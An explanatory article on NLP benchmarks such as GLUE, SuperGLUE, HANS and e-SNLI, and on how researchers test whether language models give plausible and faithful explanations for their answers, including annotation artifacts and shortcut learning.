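# Testing whether language models can explain their decisions: benchmarks and human ratings beyond GLUE

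## What GLUE scores, and what counts as an explanation

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to classify, complete or write language. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with stored correct answers. One of the best known is GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built it from existing English datasets and ran a public leaderboard that ranked systems by a single number. Researchers came to treat GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, as general markers of progress, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021).

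That number measures how well a system's answers match the stored ones. It does not show whether the system can give a reason for an answer, or whether a person would understand and accept the reason. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) observes that the vast majority of popular benchmarks have the same limitation.

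### Nine tasks, one average

A GLUE item is one sentence or a pair of sentences. In eight of the nine tasks, the system picks one of two or three labels; in STS-B, it gives a number. The last column below shows the score on each task, on a scale of 100, of the strongest baseline that Wang and colleagues trained in 2018.

| Task | What the system decides | Measure | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
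| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical English | Matthews correlation | 33.6 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | Accuracy | 90.4 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | Accuracy / F1 | 78.0 / 84.4 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | Accuracy / F1 | 84.3 / 63.1 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | Pearson / Spearman correlation | 74.2 / 72.3 |
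| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither | Accuracy on familiar / unfamiliar kinds of text | 74.1 / 74.5 |
| QNLI | Whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question | Accuracy | 79.8 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another or not | Accuracy | 58.9 |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence still follows once a noun replaces its pronoun | Accuracy | 65.1 |

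Accuracy is the share of items on which the system's label matches the stored one. It overstates a system's ability when one label is much more common than the other, so some tasks use other metrics. F1 combines the share of predicted paraphrases that are correct with the share of actual paraphrases that the system found. Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with uninformed guessing scoring 0. The two correlations for STS-B measure how closely the system's similarity scores follow those of human annotators.

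The leaderboard site calculates the overall score by averaging the two measures for each task that has two, then averaging the nine task scores. For the baseline in the table, that is (33.6 + 90.4 + 81.2 + 73.7 + 73.25 + 74.3 + 79.8 + 58.9 + 65.1) / 9 = 70.0. Each task counts for one ninth of the score, even though WNLI has 146 test items and QQP has 391,000.

The GLUE score is (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9, where each s is the mean of one task's measures m(ŷ, y), ŷ stands for the system's answers and y for the stored ones. If a system also gave a reason for each answer, the quality of that reason would not affect the score. In a rather extreme case, WNLI, none of the 2018 baselines did better than giving the most common label every time, which scores 65.1, so Wang and colleagues entered that constant answer in place of the systems' own predictions. More than seven of the baseline's 70 points therefore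 come from a rule that ignores the sentences.

GLUE also includes a diagnostic set of 1,100 hand-built items, each tagged for the linguistic phenomena involved, such as double negation. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold. Researchers can use the set to find where a system fails. But the scoring again compares the system's labels with the correct ones, and the results do not count toward the leaderboard average.

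By July 2019 the best system had scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert people. In response, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled eight tasks in *SuperGLUE*, including GLUE's two hardest and several that involve longer texts or question answering. Under the same averaging rule as GLUE, their strongest baseline scored 71.5, compared with an estimated 89.8 for people.

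One of the new tasks, COPA, tests reasoning about causes. A system reads that someone's body cast a shadow over the grass and must choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass had been cut. It scores a point for choosing the sun and doesn't have to explain why that is the better answer. The benchmark could hardly have included explanations, because Wang and colleagues accepted only tasks with an automatic measure that agrees well with human judgement. Writing an explanation is a text-generation task, and they noted that some tasks of this kind fail the condition because the usual measures, which count words shared with a reference text, are unreliable.

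### One item, four explanations

MNLI and RTE test natural language inference (NLI). A system receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. NLI is convenient for studying explanations because the items are short and most readers can work out the answer.

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of explanations, print an item from e-SNLI, an NLI dataset with human-written reasons. Its premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track." The hypothesis to set against it is "A white race dog runs around his yard." The correct label is contradiction. Now suppose that four models all choose that label and each adds one sentence of explanation:

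- "The dog is not running around his yard." This only restates the label.
- "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." This is the human-written reason in e-SNLI, and it is sound.
- "The dog in the premise is brown, but the dog in the hypothesis is white." This is false, since both dogs are white.
- "A dog in the middle of a race cannot also be at home in its yard." This sounds fine. But suppose that the model behind it labels any item a contradiction if the word "yard" appears in the hypothesis, whatever the premise.

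Under GLUE's rule all four models earn full credit for the item.

The item is real. Of the explanations, only the track sentence comes from the dataset, but the other three are realistic. Human writers also produce weak explanations. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) reprints one from e-SNLI that merely repeats its hypothesis. In another, the writer argues that some bikers are on a stone road because the spectators mean there must be a bike competition, which has nothing to do with the road. Wang and colleagues noticed that cues such as the word "all" were often enough for a model to do well on diagnostic items about universal statements.

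### Highlights, free text and structured explanations

The four sentences above are free-text explanations, which give reasons in ordinary language and can use words that aren't in the input. The sentence about the track has to go beyond the input because the premise and hypothesis conflict only given everyday knowledge of where race tracks usually are, which neither of them mentions.

A highlight, which many papers call a rationale, is a selection of words or passages from the input. For the race dog, it might consist of "track" and "yard". According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, researchers want highlights to be compact and also sufficient, meaning that the selected words alone support the label. Some researchers also want them to be comprehensive, meaning that no supporting evidence remains outside the selection. If a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste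 any more words on it, the two quoted words are sufficient for the label "negative". They are not comprehensive, because the refusal also supports that label.

Highlights are quick to read, but readers must work out for themselves how the highlighted words support the label. Tan goes further, arguing that evidence alone is not an explanation because it does not show how it leads to the label. One problem is that many methods score each word separately, whereas the contradiction between the dog sentences depends on "track" and "yard" together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes newer kinds of highlight that address this by marking pairs of words or pairs of passages.

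Structured explanations are also written in language, but under constraints. A common one is that the writer must give a chain of separate facts. In the race dog example, the chain is that the dog is on a race track, a race track is not part of a yard, and so the dog is not in its yard. Such chains can be long. Wiegreffe and Marasović report an average of 6.3 facts per item in a dataset of explanations for elementary-school science questions.

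Recent work adds chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers. Sun treats it as a form of explanation alongside highlights and free text. Unlike a sentence added afterwards, this text can influence the answer.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave what have become the standard definitions of two qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as independent of both the model's correctness and the explanation's faithfulness, so a convincing explanation of a wrong answer still counts as plausible. Papers from 2026 use both terms in much the same way when discussing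 self-explanations, the explanations that models give of their own answers. One of these, *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), says that a plausible explanation may merely sound reasonable.

The race-dog explanations show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The sentence about a dog in the middle of a race would lead a reader to think that the model had compared two places, but the model answered "contradiction" because of the word "yard". It would still give that answer if the premise said that the dog was running around its yard.

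The brown-dog sentence could be the reverse case, faithful but not plausible. It is not plausible because anyone can check it against the premise. But if the model had confused the colours and based its label on that, the sentence would be a faithful report of a bad reason. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can get an answer wrong and still describe accurately how it got there.

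The track sentence, the best of the four, is plausible, but whether it is faithful depends on what the model did, which cannot be determined from its wording. A second model that reacts only to "yard" could produce the same sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in testing faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

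Some uses need only plausibility. The track sentence helps a student who wants to know why the two dog sentences conflict, regardless of what happened inside the model. But confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies what it explains, so some mismatch is inevitable, and it is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

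Plausibility depends on the audience. Herrewijnen and colleagues imagine a medical explanation full of technical terms that convinces a layperson, while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning.

### Reasonableness and meaningfulness

When researchers ask people to rate explanations, they usually have them judge several qualities separately. Two matter most for the race dog example. Reasonableness is a rater's judgement that the stated reason makes sense and supports the answer. Meaningfulness is a rater's judgement that the explanation adds something relevant beyond the input and the answer. These are working definitions, and many studies measure something close to meaningfulness under the name "informativeness".

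Raters would probably give the track sentence high marks for both reasonableness and meaningfulness, and mark the brown-dog sentence down for reasonableness. A lenient rater might accept the restatement as reasonable because nothing in it is false, but it should fail on meaningfulness because it adds nothing. The mid-race sentence would do about as well as the track sentence, since raters can't know about the word "yard".

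There is no standard scale for how reasonable or informative an explanation is. *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths* (2020), for example, had five annotators compare 100 pairs of explanations for "reasonability", which included agreement with common sense, and for "informativeness", the amount of new information that helps to explain the statement. The annotators agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.429 for reasonability and 0.433 for informativeness, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures come from a single set of instructions, and a study that words its instructions differently may well be measuring something else.

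There is often little wording to compare. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrik's Cube* that evaluators of machine-written text typically lack specific training, which leaves the exact criteria to their discretion. They found no general rubric for language models' explanations across different tasks, so they wrote one with eight qualities that a rater marks as present or absent. These include plausibility and conciseness, but none is called reasonableness or meaningfulness. A mere restatement still fails at the rubric's first step because it gives no reason.

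Researchers have since tested explanations in several ways. Some compare a model's explanation with one a person wrote, or ask people or other language models to rate it. Others check whether the explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, or whether an observer can use it to predict the model's answers to new inputs. To test faithfulness, researchers often change the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change that altered the answer.

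## Why a correct label does not show a good reason

The race-dog model that answers "contradiction" whenever the word "yard" appears is hypothetical, but real classifiers have scored well on NLI benchmarks in much the same way. Researchers showed this by hiding the premise of every item.

### Labels without premises

The experiment used two large datasets, SNLI and GLUE's MNLI. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses for both. A worker read a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely not true (contradiction). One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence is that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the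 contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of them.

Workers often wrote entailed sentences by being vague about numbers, neutral ones by adding a purpose, and contradictions by adding a "not". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called such patterns annotation artifacts, meaning accidental regularities that let a model predict the label without the intended reasoning.

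To measure them, they used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of single words and two-word sequences. They trained it on the hypotheses and their labels and never gave it a premise. Without a premise, nothing entails or contradicts the hypothesis, so if the hypotheses held no clues, the classifier could do no better than always choosing the most common label.

| Test set | Always the most common label | Hypothesis only |
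| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, familiar kinds of text | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, unfamiliar kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

To find the clues, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and label, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))]. The value is high when a word appears with a label more often than expected by chance. In SNLI, "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" were associated with contradiction. Sleeping rules out almost any other activity, and changing a dog to a cat contradicts the many premises that describe photographs of dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, possibly because the instructions to workers used both words in a sample answer. Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral.

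The individual items are correct, but words are unevenly distributed across the labels, and no single word is common enough to explain the result. This makes the problem hard to fix. If a researcher deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the label is not contradiction.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether NLI models that read both sentences depended on the same clues. They split each test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard items, which it had labelled incorrectly. The strongest of the three models they tried scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On familiar MNLI text, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The split alone does not prove this, because a model can label some easy items correctly for a good reason. For example,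 it may pick "entailment" because it has learned that a dog is an animal.

The hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI still contain clues that newer models can learn. When Nie, Williams and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), it labelled 71.8% of SNLI and 62.0% of MNLI correctly, which is better than fastText had done. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Researchers deleted the premises from MNLI items and gave only the hypotheses to BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three language models of a newer design. All three scored between 35.2% and 35.8%, about the same as always choosing the most common label, while an older model still reached 45%. The researchers concluded that the newer models do not exploit artifacts. But a model that has learned from pairs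 of sentences may behave oddly when one is missing, and may still rely on the word "nobody" when it has both.

### Shortcuts that use both sentences

A model can also use both sentences and still take a shortcut. Suppose the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". A model that answers "entailment" may have worked out who paid whom, or it may have relied only on the fact that the premise contains every word in the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to separate these possibilities. HANS targets three shortcuts, each a rule about when a premise entails a hypothesis. The last column gives BERT's accuracy on items where the rule leads to the wrong answer.

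| Shortcut | The premise supposedly entails | Item on which the rule fails | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 4% |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 16% |

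HANS has 30,000 items, which McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. In half of them, the shortcut happens to give the right answer. The two labels are entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. BERT had 84% accuracy on MNLI and between 95% and 99% on the HANS items where the shortcut gives the right answer. On the other half it did far worse than guessing, because it labelled nearly everything entailment. It scored zero on items that only swap two people, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three older models did about as badly or worse overall.

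The items are somewhat hard for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 participants who missed a simple control question. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did equally well on both labels, so their mistakes don't look like the models' mistakes.

MNLI contains few training examples that would discourage a model from using the shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could label these correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

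McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new items from the HANS templates. Its accuracy now rounded to 100% on every part of HANS, while its accuracy on MNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%. Accuracy on MNLI, a GLUE task, therefore differed by only 0.3 points between a version of BERT that treated shared words as proof of entailment and one that did not.

A perfect HANS score also doesn't show how the retrained model reaches its answers, because it may have memorised the templates. When McCoy and colleagues held some templates back from the retraining, BERT handled several of them but scored zero on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis. It had probably learned from the remaining templates that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis. HANS can expose a shortcut that someone has thought of in advance, but a model that passes could be using another one.

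### What it means to beat the human score

By 2023, the human baseline ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard and 8th on SuperGLUE (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, 2023). Researchers call such benchmarks saturated because the best systems have reached or passed the human score and have little left to gain. On COPA, the task about the shadow on the grass, the best system chose the right cause or effect 99.4% of the time.

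The comparison with people is less reliable than the rankings suggest. SuperGLUE's systems answered the full test sets, while the people in most tasks answered a sample: 300 of 1,400 items in one task, 500 of 3,000 in RTE, and 100 items in each of six others. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 3% of the test set and scored 89.0, while the best of the leading systems scored 92.4. A score of 89 on a random sample of 100 items has a standard error of about three points (√(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 0.031), so most of the system's 3.4-point lead could be due to chance.

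Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour, while those on several other tasks earned $23.75. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that the low pay explains part of the gap between human and system scores on the reading task.

Some benchmark labels are also wrong. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the label for "Is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel?" is "yes". A careful reader would answer "no" and be marked wrong, while a system can get credit by picking up a pattern in the training data that happens to go with "yes", even though the passage doesn't support that answer.

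Tedeschi and colleagues also conclude that, because people who do a language task can usually say why they gave an answer, it is reasonable to expect explanations from a system that is claimed to understand language at a human level. They recommend that benchmarks collect reasons from annotators and that systems produce reasons before anyone calls them superhuman. One of their examples is a study by Kaushik and Lipton, which found that several leading question-answering systems picked the best match from what they had stored about each candidate answer, without doing any reading. None of the papers that introduced those systems had considered this possibility.

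The demand for good reasons has to be modest, because people are not reliable explainers either. Tedeschi and colleagues concede that even a person can find it difficult to give an informative reason for an NLI label, and the weak e-SNLI explanations that Tan collected support this. Explanations are also difficult to score automatically and may be unfaithful. Tedeschi and colleagues add another obstacle for benchmarks, which is that it's often unclear what form an explanation should take.

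### Harder items, the same kind of score

The more common response to saturation was to make the items harder. Nie and colleagues built Adversarial NLI by paying people to write items that a model would misclassify. A writer received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, and immediately saw how the model classified it. If the model got it right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model got it wrong, the writer explained why. Other people then checked that the target label was correct. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new items and started again.

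Over three rounds, the share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18.3% to 8.1%, then rose slightly to 8.6% when Nie and colleagues added news, fiction and other kinds of text. The test sets contain only items that fooled a model. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 91.0% on MNLI but 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds, where guessing scores 33%. A version given only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, so including the passage raised the score by 2.6 and 1.6 points in the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gap to the difficulty of the items. The gap also means that much of RoBERTa's score in those rounds did not come from comparing the passage with the hypothesis.

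One item from the third round of Adversarial NLI concerns a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The passage entails this, but the model answered "neutral". The person who wrote the hypothesis explained that people who chant a name must think they know it, and guessed that the word "believe" had misled the model. A benchmark of explanations would need reasons like this one. Adversarial NLI includes the writer's reason in its data, but a model is marked correct for answering "entailment" and doesn't have to give a reason.

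*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public website with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. The main measure is the validated model error rate, the share of submitted examples on which other people confirm that the model was wrong. In 2021 it was 33% for NLI, 34% for question answering, 35% for sentiment and 44% for hate speech. These rates are not strictly comparable because the models and writing tools differed between tasks.

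Dynabench's users can explain both why their label is right and why the model might have failed. For NLI, Kiela and colleagues began to collect the two explanations separately, but neither affects the error rate. They kept to tasks where it is easy to establish that a model is wrong, namely choosing a label or marking a stretch of text. For writing tasks, which have no single correct answer, they suggested that annotators could judge whether the generated text was good enough, but left that to further research.

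CheckList, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced, borrows from software testing and needs no opponent. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a small set of simple items with known labels that all exercise one ability, such as handling negation.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as a typo or a different place name, and checks that the model's answer stays the same.
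- A directional expectation test makes a change that should matter and checks that the answer moves the right way.

The last two types compare a model's answers with each other, so they work even on items that nobody has labelled.

An invariance test for the race dog example might change the dog's number from eight to nine, which should leave the label as contradiction. A directional test might move the dog in the premise from the track to his yard, which should change the label to entailment. The model that relies only on the word "yard" would pass the first test and fail the second, so CheckList can rule out a bad reason. But a model that passes both tests has still given only labels and no reason, and someone has to think of a revealing change before CheckList can test it.

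These scores are all for models from 2019 to 2021, so they are not a guide to what a 2026 model can do.

### Accuracy and the words that people consider important

The reasons stored in Adversarial NLI allow one check on whether accuracy and good reasons go together. In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) compared the words that influenced a model with the words that people expected to influence it. For the model, they used integrated gradients, which estimates how strongly each word pushed the model towards or away from the correct label. They inferred people's expectations from the writers' explanations. The simplest version counted an input word as important if it reappeared in the explanation, leaving out common words such as "the". A second version used models that had read the explanations. For 60 items, three of the researchers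 marked by hand the words they thought the writer had in mind.

The alignment score is the correlation r between the two sets of importance values, corrected for coincidence. For each item, C is arctanh(r) calculated with the item's own explanation, and C′ is the same quantity calculated with another item's explanation. The score is tanh of the average of C − C′, so 0 means that, on average, an item's own explanation fits the model no better than a random one.

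On the hand-marked items, the smaller of two BERT models had the highest alignment, 0.39, and its accuracy on Adversarial NLI was 48%. The larger ELECTRA model was the most accurate of the eight models, at 58%, but its alignment was only 0.20. Alignment and accuracy were almost uncorrelated across seven of the models (r = −0.09, 0.04 and −0.04 for the three versions of the measure). With the eighth included, a very weak model that ignores word order, the correlation was 0.42. Alignment did not rise with accuracy on HANS either.

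This evidence only suggests that accuracy and human-like reasons are separate qualities. One correlation differed from the others, at 0.39, when calculated with the simplest version of the measure and a larger set of items. The two automatic versions agreed only weakly with the hand marking. Prasad and colleagues also had to restrict the comparison to items that the models got wrong, because writers had explained only those. They could therefore measure whether models fail for the reasons people expect, but not whether models succeed for good reasons, which matters more here.

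### Does a good explanation show understanding?

If labels are not enough, perhaps explanations would be. Schlegel and colleagues argue that explaining something is a sufficient but not a necessary sign of understanding it. Their argument has four steps:

1. To explain something well, you must first understand it.
2. Producing a good explanation is harder than choosing the right label.
3. A system that explains well will therefore also choose labels robustly, including on unfamiliar items.
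4. The reverse does not hold. A system may understand an item and label it correctly without being able to explain it.

They conclude that benchmarks should make systems reconstruct explanations as well as predict labels. To support the third step, they cite several studies in which models that learned to predict and explain together relied less on accidental patterns.

A system could combine the "yard" classifier with a second model trained on thousands of human-written reasons. The second model receives the premise, the hypothesis and whatever label the classifier has chosen, and writes a fluent sentence justifying that label. For the race dog, the system answers "contradiction" and adds the same sentence the human writer gave, that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. If the premise instead puts the dog in his yard, the classifier still answers "contradiction", and the second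 model justifies the wrong label.

The third step fails for this system, because it explained the first item well and its labels are not robust. Success at a harder task guarantees success at an easier one only if the harder task includes the easier one. Translating a poem is harder than adding two numbers, for example, but a good translator may be bad at sums. In this system, the writer never has to work out the label it explains. The first step is also in doubt, because the writer might draw on information about tracks and yards, or it might have learned that readers tend to like sentences of the form "an X is not usually in a Y" when the label is contradiction.

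Schlegel and colleagues could reply that one good sentence does not show good performance. Over thousands of varied items, including many that the classifier gets wrong, the writer would produce obvious nonsense in support of wrong labels. This is a fair reply, and it shows that a test of explanations needs items on which the likely shortcuts fail. Tedeschi and colleagues accept that a system can give a right answer with a wrong explanation, or the reverse, so they also want it to produce supporting explanations without knowing the answer beforehand. If the writer can't see the label, it has to work out for itself how the sentences relate. With the dog in his yard in both sentences, a competent writer would describe an entailment while the classifier labelled the pair a contradiction, and the mismatch would be obvious.

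An explanation can match the label without being faithful. Schlegel and colleagues want explanations to be faithful as well as plausible, but for that they must also assume that the same process produces the explanation and the label. Training one model to produce both, as in the studies they cite, makes a shared process more likely but does not guarantee it.

The fourth step also limits what anyone can conclude from a bad explanation. If explaining is not necessary for understanding, a system that labels well and explains badly might still understand the items. This seems to conflict with the view of Tedeschi and colleagues, who count the difficulty of getting explanations out of systems as a further reason to doubt claims of human-level understanding. The two positions are compatible if the claim is that a system matches people at language in general, because giving reasons is part of what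 people do with language. A system that cannot give reasons falls short of people in that respect, even if it understands the items.

Schlegel and colleagues also suggest finding benchmark items by adapting the game behind Adversarial NLI and Dynabench, so that people look for items that a system explains badly. The benchmark would accept an item only if most annotators voted the system's explanation low in quality. Unlike the earlier benchmarks, which stored reasons without scoring them, it would score the system's reasons. The two-part system could still do well if its writer was persuasive enough, because the annotators would vote on the explanation and could not see the classifier.

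## Benchmarks that ask for the reason as well as the answer

Since 2018, several research groups have built datasets that pair each correct answer with a reason given by a person, called the reference explanation. A model must give both an answer and a reason, and researchers compare its reason with the reference. Most of these datasets contain free-text explanations, but the ERASER benchmark uses highlighted passages from the input, which are easier to score.

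### Reasons for NLI labels

The race-dog item comes from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), for which 6,325 crowd workers explained the labels of SNLI's 570,000 sentence pairs. A worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. The explanation also had to include other words, to show how the highlighted ones were connected. In one pair labelled a contradiction, the premise is that an adult dressed in black holds a stick, and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation and test pair has three.

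Some workers just filled in a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". About 11% of the explanations were close to such a template, and Camburu and colleagues had workers write new ones. They then graded a sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and estimated a final error rate of 9.6%. The rate was 19.6% for entailment, partly because an entailed hypothesis often repeats most of the premise, and workers tended to repeat it again instead of explaining anything.

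Camburu and colleagues then returned to the problem of hypotheses that give away the label. They trained one small neural network to choose the label from the hypothesis alone, and another to write the explanation from the same input. On the first 100 test items, the first network got 66 labels right. The second network's explanations scored 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete ones. Camburu and colleagues concluded that producing a correct explanation from accidental clues is about ten times harder than producing a correct label.

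Part of that gap is unrelated to clues, because their networks wrote poor explanations even when they had both sentences. A network that also read the premise got 80 of the same 100 labels right, but only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 items, or about 28, were correct. Hiding the premise reduced the number of correct labels from 80 to 66 and the number of correct explanations from about 28 to about 7. The clues therefore seem to help much less with explanations than with labels, although this rests on 100 items that the researchers graded themselves.

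That second network chose a label first and then explained it. Its accuracy on the full test set was 83.96%, nearly the same as the 84.01% of a network that gave no explanations. Camburu and colleagues also reversed the order. One network wrote an explanation from the two sentences, and another chose the label from the explanation alone. The best version's label accuracy was 81.71%, and 64.27% of the explanations the researchers graded were correct.

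The reversed order makes the label come from the explanation, but it may not fix the flaw in the two-part system that pairs a "yard" classifier with a fluent writer. Explanations in e-SNLI often reveal the label through their wording, and a network that read only the human-written explanations recovered the label 96.83% of the time. The writing network could therefore predict contradiction from the word "yard" and produce a sentence typical of contradictions. The second network would read the label correctly from that sentence, but the label would still come from the shortcut.

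### Reasons for everyday knowledge

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected a similar dataset called CoS-E. It adds explanations to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

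For each question in CoS-E, one worker saw the correct option, highlighted words in the question and wrote an explanation of at least four words. CoS-E covers 8,560 questions from the first version of CommonsenseQA, which has three options per question, and 10,962 from a harder version with five. Rajani and colleagues removed explanations such as "this is the only option that is obvious", but acknowledge that many of the rest are noisy.

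Their own system also explains before it answers. GPT, an early language model, reads the question and options and writes an explanation. BERT then reads the explanation and chooses an option. On the validation questions with three options, this raised BERT's accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6%. On the test questions, the system scored 64.7%, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier system and 95.3% for people.

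The gain disappeared on the harder version, where BERT scored 55.7% with the explanations and 56.7% without them. Rajani and colleagues found nothing obviously wrong with the explanations. For a question about where to store spare linens, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place for them, but BERT still didn't choose the correct option, "dresser drawers". Label accuracy is thus a poor guide to the quality of an explanation, even when the explanation is part of the input, because accuracy also depends on how well the second model can use the explanation.

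ECQA, from 2021, is another set of explanations for CommonsenseQA. Its explanations also cover why the other options are wrong. For a question whose answer is "Thailand", the explanation is that monkeys live in the wild there and that none of the other options is a wild place.

### Choosing a reason and writing one

SemEval is a competition in which teams submit systems for shared language tasks. For its 2020 edition, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, set a task called ComVE, short for Commonsense Validation and Explanation. It has three subtasks, which take a system from recognising nonsense to explaining it:

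1. The system reads two similar statements, "John put a turkey into a fridge" and "John put an elephant into the fridge", and picks the one that does not make sense.
2. The system reads only the nonsensical statement and picks the best of three reasons. The options are that an elephant is much bigger than a fridge, that elephants and fridges are both usually white, and that an elephant cannot eat a fridge.
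3. The system reads the nonsensical statement and writes a reason of its own.

For each item, one crowd worker wrote the two statements and the three options, and two others each wrote a further reason without seeing the first. Every item therefore has three references for the third subtask. The organisers accepted about 30% of submissions, which left 11,997 items, including 1,000 in the test set.

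The best system on the first subtask scored 97.0%, compared with 99.1% for people. The best system on the second scored 95.0%, compared with 97.8% for people. The human scores come from a separate set of trial items, so the comparison is approximate.

A score of 95% for choosing the right reason may overstate a system's ability to explain, because the options contain the same kind of clue as the hypotheses in SNLI. Words such as "not" and "cannot" are about three times as common in the correct reasons as in the wrong ones in the training data, and about 40% more common in the validation and test data. The correct reasons are also longer on average. A system could use these patterns without connecting the reason to the statement. Many top teams also trained on a collection of commonsense sentences that the organisers had shown to the workers for inspiration, and the organisers suspect that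 this made the task easier.

The third subtask has no options to give anything away. To judge the written reasons, the organisers took 100 test items and had three crowd workers rate each system's reason on this scale:

- 0: the reason is ungrammatical, incomprehensible or unrelated to the statement.
- 1: the reason only negates or paraphrases the statement, and a better one is clearly possible.
- 2: the reason is relevant and appropriate but has small errors or unnecessary parts, or it only negates the statement but a better reason is hard to find.
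- 3: the reason is a solid explanation of why the statement makes no sense.

Each system's score is the average of its 300 ratings. The best of the 17 systems scored 2.10, and human-written reasons scored 2.58. So the gap between systems and people was much wider for writing a reason than for choosing one.

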